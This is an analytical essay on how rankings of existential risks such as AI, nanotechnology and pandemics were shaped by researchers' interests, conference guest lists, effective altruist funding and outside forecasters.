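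These people aren't typical either. Irving and Nanda were interviewed for a series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that approached people through its own contacts and says its sample isn't representative. Safety teams are over-represented, and most of those who agreed to take part had something to say. Older collections of personal estimates already covered almost the whole possible range. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, from 2025, lists estimates from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that they use different definitions of doom. A few more estimates near the top or middle of that range don't show that opinion has changed.

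Larger groups have also given new estimates, but mostly for disasters short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. COVID-19 far exceeded both figures but did not come close to causing human extinction. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI disaster that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, which is far worse but still well short of extinction.

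Nobody seems to have published a new table of extinction risks by source in the second half of 2026. The recent figures are for AI alone, so they widen its lead over pandemics and nuclear war only if estimates for those risks have stayed the same. This is uncertain for pandemics, because Hinton's first examples of how an AI might kill everyone included "very nasty viruses".

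## Who made the rankings, and what their interests explain

Between 2002 and 2020, a small group of colleagues in Oxford wrote or contributed to most of the best-known lists of existential risks. When so few people supply the rankings, a change in their interests can look like a change in the dangers. Judging how much their interests shaped the rankings requires knowing why they took up the subject, when their funding arrived, and whether people with other interests ranked the risks in the same order.

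### The technologies they hoped for

Many of the people who first warned about nanotechnology and superintelligence began as enthusiasts. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the study of existential risk to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. A community of transhumanists formed in the late 1980s and 1990s, helped by the internet. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky belonged to an especially optimistic branch, which expected machine intelligence to transform the world and wanted to help bring that about. Thinking about the benefits of these technologies led some transhumanists to think about their dangers.

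Transhumanists had been counting on biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, the same three technologies that Bostrom named as significant risks in 2012. Their hopes help explain why these technologies appeared on Bostrom's lists so early, but not how he ranked them. Someone who wants a technology has a motive to play down its dangers, but also a motive to stress them so that people develop it carefully. Transhumanists hoped for both nanotechnology and AI, yet only nanotechnology later dropped off the lists.

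Researchers' interests may explain one early change. Leslie's 1996 catalogue had a section on dangerous ideas, including religious ones, but Bostrom's 2002 list did not, although no new evidence had shown that fanatics were harmless. Beard and Torres attribute the omission to transhumanists' preoccupation with technology. Dangerous people became a serious topic again around 2017, when Émile Torres began writing about "agential risk", the risk from anyone who would cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Torres therefore has a stake in this account, but anyone can compare the two lists. The omission is also partly a matter of classification, because Bostrom's first entry, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, requires someone who wants to misuse it.

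Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005, three years after he published his list. Sandberg and Ord joined the staff, and the institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Similar organisations followed: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, after what the institute called "increasing administrative headwinds" within the philosophy faculty.

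For most of this period the field was tiny. In the early 2010s, Bostrom searched a large database of academic papers and found about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. With so little competition, a single paper or conference could influence the rankings for years.

### The 2008 guest list

The July 2008 Oxford conference where Sandberg and Bostrom ran their survey shows how organisers might influence a ranking without meaning to. It had twenty talks between Friday morning and Sunday afternoon, not counting the opening and closing remarks. Three were about asteroids, comets and other threats from space, two about nuclear weapons, and two about influenza and biotechnology. Climate change, AI and molecular manufacturing had one each.

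The questionnaire had no row for asteroids or climate change, despite talks on both. Objects from space received the most attention, but participants could not rank asteroids even if that attention had made them worry most about them. The choice of rows therefore limited the ranking more than the choice of talks did.

The speakers may have mattered more than the number of talks. Yudkowsky, who gave the talk on AI, was already a leading advocate of the view that AI could end humanity. He also gave a general talk on how to think about the end of the world. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder spoke about molecular manufacturing, and Phoenix had spent years warning about nanotechnology weapons. The speakers did not include Richard Jones or Philip Moriarty, the British physicists who later told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing was a long way off.

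One extreme answer barely moves a survey's median, but the median can depend heavily on who is invited. Suppose 60 people answer. Of these, 35 expect assemblers to work and give nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction, while the other 25 are sceptics who say 0.1%. The median is 5%. If the organisers had invited sceptical chemists in place of ten of the believers, the median would have been 0.1%, and nanotechnology would have fallen from joint first place to near the bottom without anyone changing their mind.

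But the participants didn't simply repeat the organisers' views. The organisers put molecular manufacturing under the heading "Unintended Consequences", yet participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. They may also have filled in the form before Sunday's talks on AI and nanotechnology. The programme shows whom the organisers wanted people to hear, but not who was in the audience or what they believed when they arrived.

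The guest list is more useful for explaining what happened afterwards. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord all attended the 2008 conference and went on writing about AI. Nanotechnology, the subject of Phoenix's talk, had fewer advocates, and by 2022 hardly anyone in existential risk research worked on it.

### When the money arrived

Effective altruists usually decide what to fund by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much good extra work on it could do. They do not fund risks in order of likelihood. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the movement's largest funder, and its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) lists tractability among its criteria. Beard and Torres say that many effective altruists gave priority to AI safety because it seemed tractable and neglected, not necessarily because they thought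 AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. It would be misleading to read grants as a ranking of existential risks, since about 63% of the $2.6 billion recorded since 2012 in *Historical EA funding data*, a tally from 2022, went to global health, which appears on no list of such risks.

The dates of the grants are more informative, because if money had put AI at the top of the rankings, spending on AI should have grown before the estimates did. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) adds up Open Philanthropy's grants up to the beginning of December 2021. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) does the same for one year's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller donor that gave away $34 million. The table compares these totals with an estimate of all effective altruist giving in 2019 and two of the best-known risk estimates. The last column is calculated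 by division.

| Date | Measure | AI | Biological risks | AI ÷ biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford survey, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |
| 2019 | Effective altruist giving | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 |
| 2020 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| To December 2021 | Open Philanthropy, all grants so far | $196 million | $99 million | 2.0 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 86% of grants | 7% of grants | 12 |

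(The two risk estimates are for engineered pandemics only.)

AI was already well ahead of engineered pandemics in the 2008 survey, before effective altruism had become an organised movement. In 2019 effective altruists still gave the two causes almost the same amount of money. Most large donations to AI safety therefore came after AI had reached the top of the rankings, so they cannot have put it there. Before those donations, AI had the attention of a few people with little money, such as Yudkowsky, whose institute was already working on it.

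By 2025 at least one fund favoured AI by a much larger factor than either estimate suggests. The rows come from different donors, so they don't measure a steady trend, and not all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants concerned existential risk. A fund can also sensibly put most of its money into a risk that is only three times as likely as the next one if it thinks that other donors are neglecting that risk or that there is little time left to act.

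The FTX Future Fund, a large donor to both AI safety and pandemic prevention, collapsed in late 2022 and left a big gap in the funding for both. If risk estimates depended closely on funding, they should have fallen. Instead, Metaculus users had more than doubled their estimate for AI by the summer of 2023, and Ord left his figures roughly unchanged. This is weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy expanded its own work on global catastrophes after the collapse. But Ord also thought nuclear risk had grown, even as the main donor to that field was leaving.

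Since 2022, spending has moved further towards AI. Jacco found in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* that over about five years Open Philanthropy had increased its grants for AI while giving roughly the same amount to other risks to humanity's long-term future. A reader who knew the field doubted that funding for other risks had stayed level, because the Cambridge centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and an organisation that plans how to feed people after a disaster had all shrunk. Both could be right if the money for other risks had gone to different recipients. The figures for 2025 are uncertain because Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing as much as half of that year's grants for catastrophic risks.

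80,000 Hours, whose career advice sends many people into the field, also turned towards AI in 2025. Kairos, which recruits people for AI safety work and supports them, has announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving over two years. That is about half of what the same donor had given to all biosecurity work by the end of 2021.

Even if money didn't put AI first in the rankings, it may help keep it there, because grants pay for experts who will answer later surveys. Suppose half the experts in a survey work on AI and put its extinction risk at 5%, while the other half work on other hazards and put it at 1%. The average is 3%. If funders then pay for enough new AI specialists to bring their share to four-fifths, the average rises to 4.2%, even if each group's estimate stays the same.

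### A small field of like-minded people

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the best-known case that shared values and dependence on donors distort the study of existential risk. They wrote as insiders, Cremer at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They argue that the dominant approach combines three beliefs that few people share: transhumanism, total utilitarianism, and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism says that people should create as much well-being as possible, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism in some situations requires choosing whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

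Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

The field's money also comes from a narrow group. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the Cambridge centre. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, founded Open Philanthropy. In a later version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that the dominant approach is aligned with the interests of elites "who are also contributing to existential risk".

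Values affect the rankings through the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it never developed advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would consider this as bad as extinction. People who don't would see little sense in ranking technological stagnation high. But Ord's table doesn't list stagnation, and the highest-ranked risks could all kill a great many people, so someone who cares only about people alive today would also want to prevent them.

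This criticism explains what stayed the same in the rankings better than it explains what changed. The three beliefs were present in Bostrom's work in 2002 and 2003, when nanotechnology led his list, and were still present in 2020, when nanotechnology no longer had its own row. A fixed set of values can't by itself explain why one technology replaced another as the leading concern. People with those values did gain influence as the field grew, which could explain a change, but the older lists came from much the same circle.

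Donors' interests don't clearly favour one order either. People who made their money in technology may find AI more interesting than soil erosion, but ranking AI first could also encourage governments to restrict an industry in which some of these donors invest. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp found a clearer sign of such interests in the remedies researchers recommended. They observed that researchers were often willing to stop dangerous work in biology but reluctant to stop or delay AI, even though Ord ranked AI as the greater danger. One of their explanations is that AI is central to the future these researchers want, while experiments on dangerous pathogens are not. If so, enthusiasm for AI affected the remedies researchers proposed without lowering their estimate of the risk.

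Beard and Torres raise the possibility that researchers have withheld criticism for fear of losing funding for the field. Such self-censorship is hard to measure because unspoken criticism leaves no record. It would matter most for someone who privately thought AI risk was ranked much too high, since they might be arguing against the source of their own salary, and less for a critic whose favoured risk also had donors.

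### Risks that don't fit on a list

Ranking risks requires treating them as separate causes, and some researchers don't think disasters work that way. Beard and Torres describe a newer school of researchers who study how systems fail together, including what makes societies vulnerable, how exposed they are, and how a shock in one place spreads. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge classified catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent it. The same year, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that a modest shock could cause an existential catastrophe if society was fragile enough.

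On this view, ranking climate change above or below nuclear war makes little sense, because a real collapse might involve both, along with a food shortage and a failed government. People who think this way are less likely to publish a table with one probability per hazard. The published rankings therefore come mainly from researchers who find such tables useful, and under-represent those who would give more weight to environmental decline.

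Bostrom's approach has also been cited far more often. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of his two main papers on existential risk by May 2021, compared with 24 for the paper by Liu and colleagues. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. One reason is that Bostrom's first paper had been out for 16 years longer. Still, a newcomer looking for a way to classify existential risks was far more likely to begin with Bostrom.

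Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whom Beard and Torres discuss, argues that scholars prefer "sexy" risks, which arrive suddenly, fit within one academic discipline and involve impressive technology. "Unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion, fresh-water shortages and overpopulation, build up slowly and require several disciplines. Her distinction fits the low profile of environmental decline on most lists since 2002, but not the fall in nanotechnology's ranking, since that risk is also sudden and technologically impressive.

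The critics also have interests. Kuhlemann campaigns on population, one of the risks she considers neglected. Kemp later led the 2022 paper that called catastrophic climate change dangerously under-studied. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence don't make his wrong. But they suggest that a more varied field would produce several rankings rather than one neutral one.

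### What outsiders did

The field's main defence is that people may study AI most because the arguments for worrying about it are good. If so, attention and money should follow the arguments, as they mostly seem to have done, and outsiders with other interests should eventually agree.

The Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is the longest-running outside comparison. According to Beard and Bronson, the Bulletin formally added climate change to the factors behind the Clock in 2007. Disruptive technologies, which include AI and biological weapons, became a third factor shortly before early 2023. Researchers at the 2008 conference had already ranked AI joint first.

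The Bulletin moved the hands of the Doomsday Clock much closer to midnight while AI was rising in the rankings, but mostly for reasons other than AI. In 2015 it moved them from five minutes to midnight to three because relations between the United States and Russia were getting worse, the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals, and governments had no adequate plan for climate change. In 2020 it moved them closer to midnight than ever before, citing unstable international politics and the collapse of a major nuclear treaty. Researchers at the Cambridge centre endorsed that decision. A few weeks later, Ord published his book, in which he estimated that the existential risk from AI was a hundred times that from nuclear war.

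The Clock and the table measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. The Clock gives a single time for all dangers together, and the Bulletin sets it partly to persuade people to act. If nuclear danger fell while danger from AI rose by the same amount, the hands might not move. They also respond to current crises, which hardly affect an estimate for a century. The Clock can therefore show when the Bulletin began to take AI seriously, but not how the Bulletin would rank AI against other dangers.

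AI researchers and forecasters offer a more direct comparison. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Most of them had no connection with effective altruism, which supports the defence, although they had spent months discussing the questions with people who had such a connection. AI researchers' median estimate did not rise until the 2024 survey, ten years after Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

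Outsiders' agreement with the field's rankings is weaker evidence because the field worked hard to obtain it, and a minister who repeats Ord's ranking adds no evidence for it. Cremer and Kemp point out that by 2021 a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, Britain's prime minister Boris Johnson had referred to Ord, and a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government.

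The timing suggests that outsiders were not merely deferring to insiders. If they had been, their estimates should have risen soon after *Superintelligence* in 2014 or *The Precipice* in 2020, but the sharp rise among Metaculus users came when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared and anyone could try them. Insiders had made the same argument for years, and many outsiders seem to have accepted it only once they could see for themselves how quickly AI was improving.
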